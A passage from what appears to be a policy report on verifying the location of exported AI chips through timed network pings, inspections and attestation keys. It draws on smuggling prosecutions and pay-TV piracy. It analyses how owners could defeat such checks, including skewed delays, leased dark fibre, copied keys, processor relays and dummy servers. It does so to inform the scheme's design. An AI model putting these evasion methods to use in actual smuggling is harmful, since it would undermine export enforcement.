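| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

To rule out all of China by measuring from Singapore, the official has to use the distance to the nearest Chinese territory, Hainan. The island is a little under 2,000 kilometres away, which lowers the fibre limit to just under 20 milliseconds. That still gives a data centre in Kuala Lumpur ample time to respond. In Gdansk, where the limit is one millisecond, the signature alone might take that long.

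Published accuracy figures are encouraging, but they come from regions with good networks. IAPS's later outline cites two studies that located computers to within about 100 kilometres, one in Europe using 80 landmarks and one in the United States using 450. Smugglers mostly route chips through Southeast Asia, and someone would have to repeat the measurements there before a government relied on them.

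### Why delay helps a smuggler less than a private line

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If the owner of a chip in Kuala Lumpur adds 20 milliseconds, the circle around Singapore in which the chip could be grows in radius by 2,000 kilometres and takes in Hainan. To make a chip in Shenzhen look closer to Singapore, a smuggler would need its reply to arrive sooner than a signal could make the trip. VPNs and proxies can hide the chip's internet address, but they don't help because they lengthen the route.

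A smuggler may still benefit from a vague result if the rules presume that chips are compliant when their location is unclear. IAPS therefore proposes a fixed time limit, after which the official would treat the chip as possibly in a restricted country. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a deliberately slowed chip might appear to be almost anywhere on Earth, which would be suspicious.

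The argument that delay can't bring a chip closer applies only if the official uses the timings to rule places out. Some methods instead calculate the chip's most likely position from several landmarks. An owner can mislead these by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If the official had used circles, the same delays would only have enlarged some of them, and all would still have contained the true position.

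Private lines are a greater danger. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. The calibration in the second step therefore assumes that messages usually cover less ground than they could at full speed. In the outline, about 95% of the landmarks' own measurements fall below the calibration curve. This makes the circles small enough to be useful, but the chip is only probably inside them.

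In a hypothetical example, the curve converts a reply time of 18 milliseconds into a distance of 900 kilometres. If the signal travelled at the full speed of light in fibre, the chip could be 1,800 kilometres away. An owner with a direct cable of that length could therefore make the chip appear half as far away as it is.

Companies can lease such cables as "dark fibre", which is unused fibre already in the ground. IAPS put the price of one strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a direct line from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 1,550 miles, would cost between $155,000 and $2.3 million a month. One line could serve thousands of chips because the challenges and replies are tiny, and a company that already leases a line could send them over it at almost no extra cost. But even a perfect line needs 25 milliseconds for the round trip. Replies would therefore arrive too late for a strict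 time limit at a landmark near Kuala Lumpur, though they would meet a limit that the official has relaxed to allow for bad connections.

The owner might also break into the landmarks and falsify their clocks. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. The Chinese state could easily get physical access to landmarks inside China, but a scheme for showing that a chip is not in China can work without them.

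### Slow replies from honest owners

Strict limits cause false alarms. IAPS recorded an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A reply time of 356 milliseconds gives a distance limit of 35,600 kilometres, and the official learns nothing from that because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

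When IAPS tried the strictest rule, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, on real connections, it estimated that more than half of devices that were close enough might fail. If an official checked 100,000 chips that were all close enough, 50,000 could fail even though their owners had done nothing wrong.

Repeating the check removes failures caused by temporary network congestion. It doesn't help a data centre whose internet provider always routes messages through another country. In that case, the verifier has to use a landmark with a better connection to the data centre or ask the provider about its routes, and IAPS suggests both options.

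A fast reply is therefore much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. If the key is safe, a reply within 6 milliseconds makes it almost certain that chip 4711 is not in Shenzhen. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. Such a slow reply gives the official a reason to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

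### What exactly the official has timed

A copied key defeats any timing scheme. A program running in Singapore with chip 4711's key can answer the Singapore landmark in under a millisecond, wherever the chip is.

If firmware can use the key but not read it, an attacker who takes over the firmware gains much less, because every challenge still has to travel to the chip and back. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. But many of the attacks on TPMs and server processors since 2019 extracted the key without physically removing anything.

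The server itself can also act as a relay. Most accelerators cannot run the timing protocol themselves, according to the IAPS outline, so the server's main processor handles the messages for them. IAPS specifies that the processor should pass on only messages that the accelerator has signed, and should have no way to copy the accelerator's credentials. If the accelerator signs only once, when the connection opens, and the processor then answers the 20 timed pings by itself, the test measures the distance to the processor, and the accelerator could be in another country. To prevent this, each timed reply has to contain something that only the accelerator could have calculated from that particular challenge. Brands and Chaum's method would meet this requirement without a signature for every ping, if the accelerator itself answered the timed bits.

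Newer products that combine the processor and the accelerator in one module make this easier, because the two can't be far apart.

Even a perfect timing scheme can't show which machine is doing the work. A one-microsecond error changes the calculated distance by 100 metres. To tell chip 4711 from a chip in a rack one metre away, the official would have to measure the round trip to within about 10 nanoseconds, but ordinary internet delays vary by milliseconds.

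A renter can ensure that the GPU that gave the attestation also does the job by encrypting its data so that only that GPU can read it. An export official doesn't supply the data and so has no such control. This hardly matters for catching smuggled chips, since the official only wants to know where each chip is. It matters much more for verifying what the chips in a declared data centre are computing.

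### The evidence that it can work

In its 2024 study, IAPS recommended timing after comparing it with two alternatives. A chip could report its position from GPS satellites, but the signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. The verifier could instead infer the position from network information, such as the chip's internet address or nearby Wi-Fi, but one researcher defeated a version of this for less than $120. IAPS thought that a timing scheme would probably need only new software, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

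Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That would still be small compared with the value of the chips, since 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each cost $4 billion.

Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s in servers rented from Google rather than purpose-built ones. This is good evidence that the necessary key and software work on a chip Nvidia has already sold in large numbers. A demonstration with a cooperative owner cannot show how often legitimate chips fail the check or how well the scheme resists smugglers, and Transformer gives no figures for either.

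The most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

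The middle column of this table gives an example of how an owner might defeat each method. The two prices come from IAPS.

| Method | An example of how an owner might defeat it | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Show the inspector a decoy | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Send the chip to another country afterwards | No |
| Video inspection | Film dummy machines | No |
| Inventory management tool | Enter false records | No |
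| GPS | Fake the satellite signals, for about $200 | No |
| Network-based location | Disguise the chip's network, for under $120 | No |
| Timed pings | Copy the key | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Security has to be a separate test because a smuggler can make GPS report a location of their choosing, even though GPS can be accurate to three metres and an owner can repeat the reading every minute.

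CSET recommends a central system of pings, which its cost simulations also favoured, with inspections to follow up leads. It wants an independent organisation, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, to run the servers, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest in reporting them missing. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

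CSET's support is qualified, because it finds that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that it thinks the debate has neglected. It would first let companies choose and test methods, and leave any mandate for a single method until later. That fits the evidence, because there is little published work on false alarms in the countries that matter most.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the tracking mandates well before March 2026, when it called them untested and potentially infeasible. In July 2025, it joined other industry bodies in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider them. In their letter, quoted by Transformer, they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation and warned that the requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its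 stated goals".

Calling such a scheme "untested" is fair if that means nobody has run one on 100,000 chips whose owners might be hostile, but calling it "infeasible" is harder to defend. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and didn't think it would be much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a full system might take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. The Huizenga draft gives exporters one year and requires no new hardware.

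Nvidia has also reportedly said in private that it could implement chip tracking. MIT Technology Review published its interview with Representative Foster on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The private assurance reportedly went further than anything Nvidia had said in public, but the only evidence for it is the recollection of Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Newsroom America reports that Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt such tools voluntarily.

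Nvidia has since moved closer to Foster's account. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He didn't explain how the software locates a chip. A company can easily collect location data from customers who cooperate, and "of course we can do this" probably doesn't have to mean more than that. Neither Foster's account nor Huang's statement addresses whether an owner could falsify the data.

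The same distinction applies to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which says that methods of showing where a chip is shipped are mature. That may be true for a manufacturer that wants to track its own supply chain.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that even a correct location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company, or it could belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about context is right, and better timing wouldn't answer it. But it doesn't count against a check for smuggling, where a chip's presence in China is itself the violation. The objection about feasibility applies to a more ambitious system than the one IAPS and CSET propose. A weekly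 check would be enough to notice that a chip has left Malaysia.

A remaining objection is that timed pings could hurt sales. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. Timed pings require neither and reveal nothing about the data on the chip, but foreign buyers may still prefer a chip that doesn't report to Washington. As Transformer notes, that could help Chinese competitors such as Huawei, although their chips remained well behind.

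### What smugglers have actually needed

In the American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, the spoofing involved labels and shipping papers, not cryptography. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes an investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu and others had falsified the shipping papers. In a related complaint, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The paperwork allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts.

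In the Super Micro case, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of servers were diverted this way between late April and mid-May 2025. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but did not work.

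The manufacturer's staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants then prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates this inspection to December 2025 and says the indictment mentions a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

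Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges. The allegations against Liaw remain unproven.

A serial number on a sticker is the easiest identity to copy, and in this case a hair dryer was enough to move the sticker. The inspections that CSET favours would expose such dummies only if the inspectors switched on a random sample of the machines and challenged them.

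Regular pings might have raised the alarm much sooner. About seven months passed between the shipments of spring 2025 and the December inspection, so a weekly check would have produced some thirty missed replies from every diverted server. But the buyer could have explained them all by claiming that the servers were still in their boxes, as the dummies in the warehouse allegedly were. A chip without power cannot reply, and a new data centre may have legitimate reasons for storing servers for months.

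A location rule therefore needs a deadline for each exported chip's first location check and a limit on how long the chip may then go without responding. The IAPS outline would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that no chip could stop responding without explanation. It also suggests that chips could eventually slow down or stop working after failed checks, once the system had proved accurate enough. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Either measure would make it harder for smugglers to use chips that don't respond, but a false alarm could also slow or block an honest owner's chip.

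## Preparing for the first successful attack

Once officials check signatures, a smuggling ring with thousands of chips will have a reason to pay for an attack more sophisticated than false labels. The record of smartcards and TPMs suggests that such an attack will eventually succeed. The damage will depend on how many chips one attack compromises and on whether the chipmaker and the officials planned for it.

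### How far one break spreads

An attacker who extracts a key unique to one chip can impersonate only that chip, but an attacker who obtains a secret shared by all chips of a model, or a program that can read the key out of any of them, can impersonate them all.

A chip design can contain both unique and shared secrets. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* analyses a claim that somebody had extracted secrets from the fuses of an Intel processor. Those secrets differ from chip to chip, but the key that encrypts them is the same in every chip made from one mask, the template for printing the circuits. An attacker who had both the fuse secrets and the shared key could forge Intel's attestations. Mithril Security expects the shared key to be far harder to read in a laboratory than the fuses, and considers a software flaw the more realistic danger. Caliptra also encrypts the secret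 in its fuses, so an assessor should ask whether the decryption key differs between chips.

| What the attacker has | What it opens | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip | Revoke its certificate |
| A laboratory method that works on one chip at a time | As many chips as the attacker has time for | Revoke the keys it learns about and improve the next design |
| A firmware flaw that exposes working keys but not the permanent secret | Every chip with the old firmware | Update the firmware and certify new keys |
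| A flaw that exposes the permanent secret | Every chip attacked before the update | Stop trusting those chips or replace them |
| The key that signs certificates | Any number of imaginary chips | Certify the genuine chips again with a new signing key |

The maker can recover from the last case, which sounds the worst, without touching any chips if it kept a reliable list of the public keys of all the chips it made.

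### Pay television's broken cards

Satellite broadcasts reach everyone, so a pay-television station scrambles the picture and lets paying customers unscramble it. In the 1990s systems that Anderson describes in his textbook *Security Engineering*, a set-top box unscrambled the picture with keys from a smartcard, which supplied a new one every half-second or so. The card calculated these keys from messages in the broadcast and a master key that all the cards held. Anyone who got the master key out of one card could make cards that worked in every box.

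The designers put the secrets in the card because they might have to change them after an attack. A card was cheap and easy to replace, while the box contained the expensive circuitry and was meant to last for years.

Pay-TV pirates typically had clones on sale within months of each new card. Replacing cards cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscribers paid less than $20 a month, so operators did not want to do it more than once a year. By mid-1995 pirate cards were costing Britain's Sky TV 5% of its revenue. Another operator lost its master keys without any attack on a card, when somebody bought a second-hand PC and recovered the operator's deleted subscriber system from the disk.

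Some genuine cards would run a short program sent with the broadcast signal, and operators used this to disable pirate cards. The operator bought pirate cards, looked for a calculation that gave a different result on them, and made the key for decrypting the picture depend on that result. Pirate cards then produced useless keys, while genuine cards kept working.

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, carried out the best-known of these countermeasures on Sunday 21 January 2001. According to The Register (2001), it disabled hacked versions of a card that had come with receivers sold between late 1996 and early 1999. Most estimates put the number of hacked cards in the United States in the thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* quotes an account that says DirecTV sent the disabling program to the cards in about sixty pieces over two months. But pirates soon found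 a way to restart the cards, and Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were involved in developing and selling workarounds.

DirecTV later replaced all its cards with a new generation, its fourth since 1994. It planned to distribute more than 15 million new cards in six months, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. Each card cost less than $10, and an executive put the cost of the exchange at "several tens of millions of dollars", or a few dollars a card.

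The pay-TV industry eventually got piracy under control with better cards and persistent litigation. The new cards had secret encryption circuits that only a few laboratories could reverse-engineer, and the industry hired or sponsored many of those laboratories. It also pursued the people who sold pirate cards. One British pirate, Chris Cary, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. Sky's consultants placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, and Sky prosecuted Cary privately when the British authorities would not.

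A chipmaker would have more trouble learning of an attack than Sky did. Pirates had to advertise their cloned cards to thousands of customers, so pay-TV operators could buy the cards and study them, while a smuggling ring can keep its method secret.

Anderson also describes how operators chose when to disable a pirate's cards. If they acted immediately, the pirate lost few customers and a competitor took over. If they waited until the pirate was well established, they ruined the pirate's reputation and the competitors had already gone out of business. An official who discovers a cloned key has a similar choice. Revoking it at once alerts the ring, while leaving it active for a few more weeks may show investigators who is running it and how many other chips respond from the same place.

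### Why nobody can post a new accelerator

An AI chip's root of trust is part of the accelerator, which the manufacturer solders to a circuit board. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion, perhaps a hundred times what DirecTV paid to replace 15 million cards. The owner would also have to hand over the old chips, which would reveal if any had been smuggled away.

Television operators face this problem too, because many newer set-top boxes have no removable card. *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016), by the television security supplier NAGRA, warns that if pirates break the main chip of such a box, usually the only remedy is a new box. NAGRA was selling a system that could fall back on a smartcard, so it had an interest in stressing the danger. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* reports that developers of countermeasures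 are cautiously optimistic that building the security into the main chip will make it harder to attack. Both views may be right, because moving the secret into the main chip can make a successful attack less likely but more expensive to recover from.

Set-top boxes have since become so cheap that operators often solder the smartcard's chip to the board and replace the whole box after an attack. The obstacle to doing the same with accelerators is their price. A server maker could put the key in a cheap plug-in card, but the owner could then move the card to another machine, and the official would be checking the card instead of the accelerator.

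### How Intel renews trust after a flaw

If replacement costs too much, the maker has to repair the chips remotely. Intel regularly does this for server processors that support confidential computing, in a process it calls trusted computing base recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds between February 2024 and February 2026. A round works roughly like this:

1. Intel corrects the flaw, releases an update and discloses the problem.
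2. It issues new certificates and new reference data, which tell verifiers which versions are up to date.
3. The owner installs the update. Some updates need new startup firmware from the server's manufacturer and a full restart.
4. The processor's next attestation shows the new version, and the verifier decides whether to keep accepting processors that still report the old one.

Intel releases new reference data on the day it discloses a flaw, but only to verifiers that request the "early" version. Verifiers that request the standard version, or do not specify one, get the new data twelve months later. For the flaws Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, the standard data will change on 10 February 2027. Until then, an official who uses the default setting could accept a server whose owner has not installed the fix.

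Fortanix, a security company, notes that valid versions of the data were once at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months in the March 2024 round and twelve in the November 2024 round. A long gap gives data centres time to test an update before they install it, but it also gives a dishonest owner a year to exploit a publicly known flaw. Export officials should therefore download the newest data themselves, because an owner who supplied it could choose the older version.

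Renewing a chip's keys does not help if the attacker has copied the permanent secret from which the chip calculates them, as the attacks on AMD's Epyc processors showed.

### Revoking a key

Television operators had trouble revoking keys because the check on who could watch ran on the cards themselves. To cut off one pirate, an operator had to give every other subscriber a new master key. At about ten messages a second, sending one to each of ten million subscribers would take more than eleven days.

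The Eurocrypt system's designers avoided this by arranging keys in a tree. Each card held its own key and the keys of its pair, its group of four, its group of eight, and so on up to the master key. One message could then deliver the new master key to half the subscribers, another to the next quarter, and so on, until only the pirate's card was left out. Ten million cards need 24 levels, and each level takes about two messages, so fewer than 50 messages are enough.

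Revocation is simpler for AI chips, because the official decides which answers to accept and only has to add the chip's certificate to a list. But everyone who checks chips needs the current list. In autumn 2025 the researchers who had extracted attestation keys from Intel processors published a program that used one of those keys to produce fake attestations. Intel revoked the key and told verifiers to download a list issued after 9 November. The checking tool that came with the program contained an older copy, so it would still accept the fakes.

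Intel could revoke that key because the researchers had used it in public. If a smuggler had been using a key secretly, Intel would not have known which one to revoke. Revoking a key also doesn't stop the chip from running, so it helps only if officials act when a chip has no valid proof.

### One identity in two places

A verifier can look for cloned keys by recording where each identity responds. If chip 4711 responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, and five minutes later responds to one in Frankfurt just as quickly, two devices must have its key.

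Software companies have caught counterfeiters by monitoring the serial numbers that customers register online. Anderson reports that Microsoft set up such a system and found that a third of the copies of Office sold in Germany were counterfeit. It traced them to a small factory near Cambridge, where almost all the staff believed they were working for an official supplier.

This method would detect a copied key if a thief copied it at the factory and the original chip was sold to an honest buyer, but not if an owner cloned the chip and kept the original offline. An inspector could test for the second case by switching off the chip during a visit while a colleague keeps sending it challenges. If the challenges are still answered, another device has a copy of the key.

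### When a chip stops answering

Pay-television cards worked until they received a message cancelling the subscription. Hobbyists wrote programs, called blockers, that stopped these messages from reaching the card, so customers could cancel and keep watching. A chip-checking scheme has the same weakness unless each successful check expires, for example after 30 days, and any chip that has not answered again by then is listed for investigation.

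Nvidia has not said whether its new requirement for foreign neoclouds will work this way. Voltgrid News points out that the company also has not said what will happen to operators that decline to use the software or whether it will share the results with the Bureau of Industry and Security outside audits.

Expiry dates do not help before a chip first goes online, so for that period officials need a record of who has it. CNAS (2025) proposed that the Bureau use its existing powers to require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership.

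### How many chips to check

Once the system exists, officials can ping every online chip at almost no cost. Inspections are far more expensive, so inspectors have to choose a sample.

Suppose a share *p* of the registered chips is missing, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *p* of being a chip that is present, so the probability that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

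1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% are missing and inspectors check 150, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

| Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a missing chip. If decoys fool three checks out of four, the chance of detecting a missing chip with 150 checks falls from 95% to about 53%, and if every missing chip has a perfect clone, it falls to zero. The formula also assumes no false alarms. If 1% of honest chips fail the check, a sample of 150 will contain at least one failure about 78% of the time even when no chips are missing.

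The most important assumption is that inspectors choose chips one by one from the whole list. In practice they would visit a few buildings and check many chips in each. Suppose 100,000 chips are listed as spread evenly over 50 data centres, but one data centre is empty, so 2% of the chips are missing. Inspectors who visit three data centres at random and check 50 chips in each make 150 checks, but have only a 6% chance of visiting the empty one. To get the benefit of random sampling, they should use pings and purchase records to decide where to go.

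Finally, the owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. The March text of the Chip Security Act listed "periodic" audits as an acceptable mechanism, and Rehman objects that these need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring chips in from elsewhere or put out dummies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

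### When a check deters

A smuggler with *n* chips will compare the cost per chip of defeating the check, *I*/*n* + *E*, with *G*, the gain from diverting one chip. The check deters the smuggler when

*I*/*n* + *E* > *G*.

Here is an example based on the laboratory attack on an Infineon TPM in 2010:

| Figure | Value | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack, *I* | $200,000 | Sourced: the estimated commercial cost of Tarnovsky's work |
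| Repeating it on one chip, *E* | $2,100 | Partly assumed: Tarnovsky's seven hours, at an assumed $300 an hour |
| Gain from diverting one chip, *G* | $20,000 | Assumed |

A ring with 1,000 chips would pay $2,300 a chip, far less than the gain. The check deters only smugglers with 11 chips or fewer, and a single server often holds eight. If a better design raised the cost of developing the attack to an assumed $5 million, the check would deter smugglers with up to 279 chips, but not the rings prosecuted in the United States, which dealt in thousands.

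Against a large ring, the designer has to raise the ring's cost per chip. *Pirate Card Rejection* proposed doing this for pay television by having genuine equipment detect counterfeit cards, so that a pirate's customers would also have needed a counterfeit set-top box. Requiring a physical fingerprint as well as a signature from an AI chip would have a similar effect, if the fingerprint proves hard to imitate.

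The government can also raise the cost of getting caught. If *q* is the probability of being caught and *P* the penalty per chip, the condition becomes

*I*/*n* + *E* + *qP* > *G*.

In February 2026 the Bureau announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China (Fortune, 2026). At that two-to-one ratio, the penalty for an accelerator with an assumed price of $40,000 would be $80,000. The ring with 1,000 chips would then be better off giving up if it had more than about a 22% chance of being caught.

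But Applied Materials is a large American company that can pay such a penalty, while a front company may have no assets by the time officials find it. If we assume officials could recover only $20,000 per chip, the chance of being caught would have to be almost 90% to deter smuggling. The calculation leaves out prison, which may worry smugglers more than a fine.

### What CSET simulated

The chance of being caught depends on how many diverted chips officials can find within their budget. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared pings with physical inspections, the two methods that had met their criteria. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET adds that pings become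 more attractive as the number of chips grows, which makes sense because one server can ping thousands of chips but an inspector has to travel to each building. It describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial".

The result is consistent, so the ranking does not depend on one particular choice of costs. But testing many scenarios does not make them realistic. Nobody has run a national ping scheme against smugglers, so any simulation has to assume how often smugglers would defeat it. If cloned keys let them hide nine out of ten of the chips that pings would otherwise find, each detection would cost ten times as much. Cloning would weaken inspections less if inspectors switched chips off and checked whether pings to those chips were still answered.

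CSET's measure also counts detections. A dollar spent on pings may flag more suspicious chips than a dollar spent on inspections, but an inspector who finds an empty rack has much better evidence for a prosecution than an official with a list of late replies. This is a good reason to combine pings with inspections, as CSET recommends.

### What the Bureau could do within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), published by IAPS, proposes a similar combination of methods that the Bureau or exporters could introduce in about a year. Timed pings would come first. If they showed something odd, an auditor could direct the owner through a live video tour or visit the site. CSET rejected video as a stand-alone method because it is not secure enough, and Avellar acknowledges that an owner could stage the scene or generate a false video with AI. Video may still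 be useful as an intermediate step, because an owner's refusal to show a rack would give the auditor a reason to visit.

The other proposals are for checks on the buyer before a sale. Exporters would use specialised software to search company records for hidden links to restricted firms. They would also check whether the buyer's stated use of the chips fits its actual business. Megaspeed, which at first had no customers, might have failed the second check. These checks do not depend on any key in the chip, so they would still work after somebody broke one. But they are much less useful after the sale, when the chips may change hands.

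Avellar designed the list around the Bureau's small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not fully close the gap. Exporters and independent auditors could do some of the checking, although the government has no system for accrediting the auditors yet.

### Leads without investigators

More leads are useless if nobody investigates them, because they then add nothing to *q* in the deterrence formula. Avellar agrees that these methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance by themselves.

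The Bureau may not be short of leads. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that smugglers had sent China chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A location scheme would add many more cases. Assuming 1% of 100,000 chips that had not been smuggled failed a weekly check, officials would have 1,000 false alarms every week. Assuming each took one working day to investigate, they would occupy 200 investigators full-time.

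Part of the answer is to sort the leads. Smugglers move servers by the hundred, while cables and power supplies usually fail a few at a time, so investigators should visit one address where 500 chips have stopped responding before they visit 500 addresses where one chip has. The age of a lead also matters, because an indictment usually describes chips that left long ago, whereas a missed ping may reach investigators while the servers are still in a warehouse or the company still has money in the bank. AI Frontiers argues that an imperfect check is useful for this reason, since early warnings would let the Bureau target its work and catch more smugglers.

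That is plausible only if somebody has the authority and staff to act within days. Congress could require the Commerce Department to report how many failed checks it received, how many it investigated and how long the investigations took.

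## Verifying chips held by a rival state

So far the official in Washington has been able to rely on Nvidia, which designed chip 4711, certified its key and gains nothing by helping a smuggler forge the chip's answers. Under a treaty between rivals, the official may not be able to rely on the chip's designer. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, each would have to check the other's data centres. The official in Washington would have to judge answers from accelerators in China that Huawei may have designed and a Chinese factory may have made, while an official in Beijing would have to judge answers from chips in Texas designed by Nvidia, which has to obey American law.

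A smuggling ring has to extract a key from a finished chip. A state with the best laboratories can do that too, but it may not need to. It can order the chip's designer to copy the keys at the factory, certify chips that do not exist, or sign special firmware that reports whatever the treaty requires. It can also have a weakness, known as a hardware Trojan, built into the circuits.

The treaty limits what chips compute as well as where they are, so the officials also need to verify the work claim, the hardest of the five to prove. Each state will want to verify the other's claim without revealing its own models, code or military projects.

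Both states have signed the treaty and can let inspectors in, which gives the officials one advantage they would not have with a smuggler, who has agreed to nothing.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Mutual suspicion has already caused trouble, even without a treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks (hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device) in the H20, its GPU for the Chinese market. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, but it noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and it claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

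Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that any such feature would help hackers and hostile states, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. This American encryption chip from 1993 gave the government a way to decrypt users' messages, and researchers found flaws in it.

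Reber gave good reasons for a company not to build a backdoor, but they would not let a Chinese official check whether Nvidia had built one. Nvidia keeps most of its firmware secret, and even a full inspection might miss something. Fudan's undocumented command went unnoticed for about four years in an access card far simpler than a GPU. An American official would have the same difficulty checking a denial from Huawei.

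The dispute matters for treaty design because the regulator treated a location check as a step towards remote control, though the check's American supporters consider it harmless. Any verification feature that one state controls alone is likely to meet the same objection.

### Why the chip's own word is not enough

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to verify an AI treaty against a state determined to cheat, and interviewed 18 experts in security, hardware and related fields. They list six challenges for anyone who wants to rely on a chip's built-in security:

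- Makers have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.
- Chipmakers neglect some good practices. They rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack a product.
- Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release.
- The verifier may not trust the designer or the factory.
- The suspect controls the building and the network around the chip.
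- Nobody can usually repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

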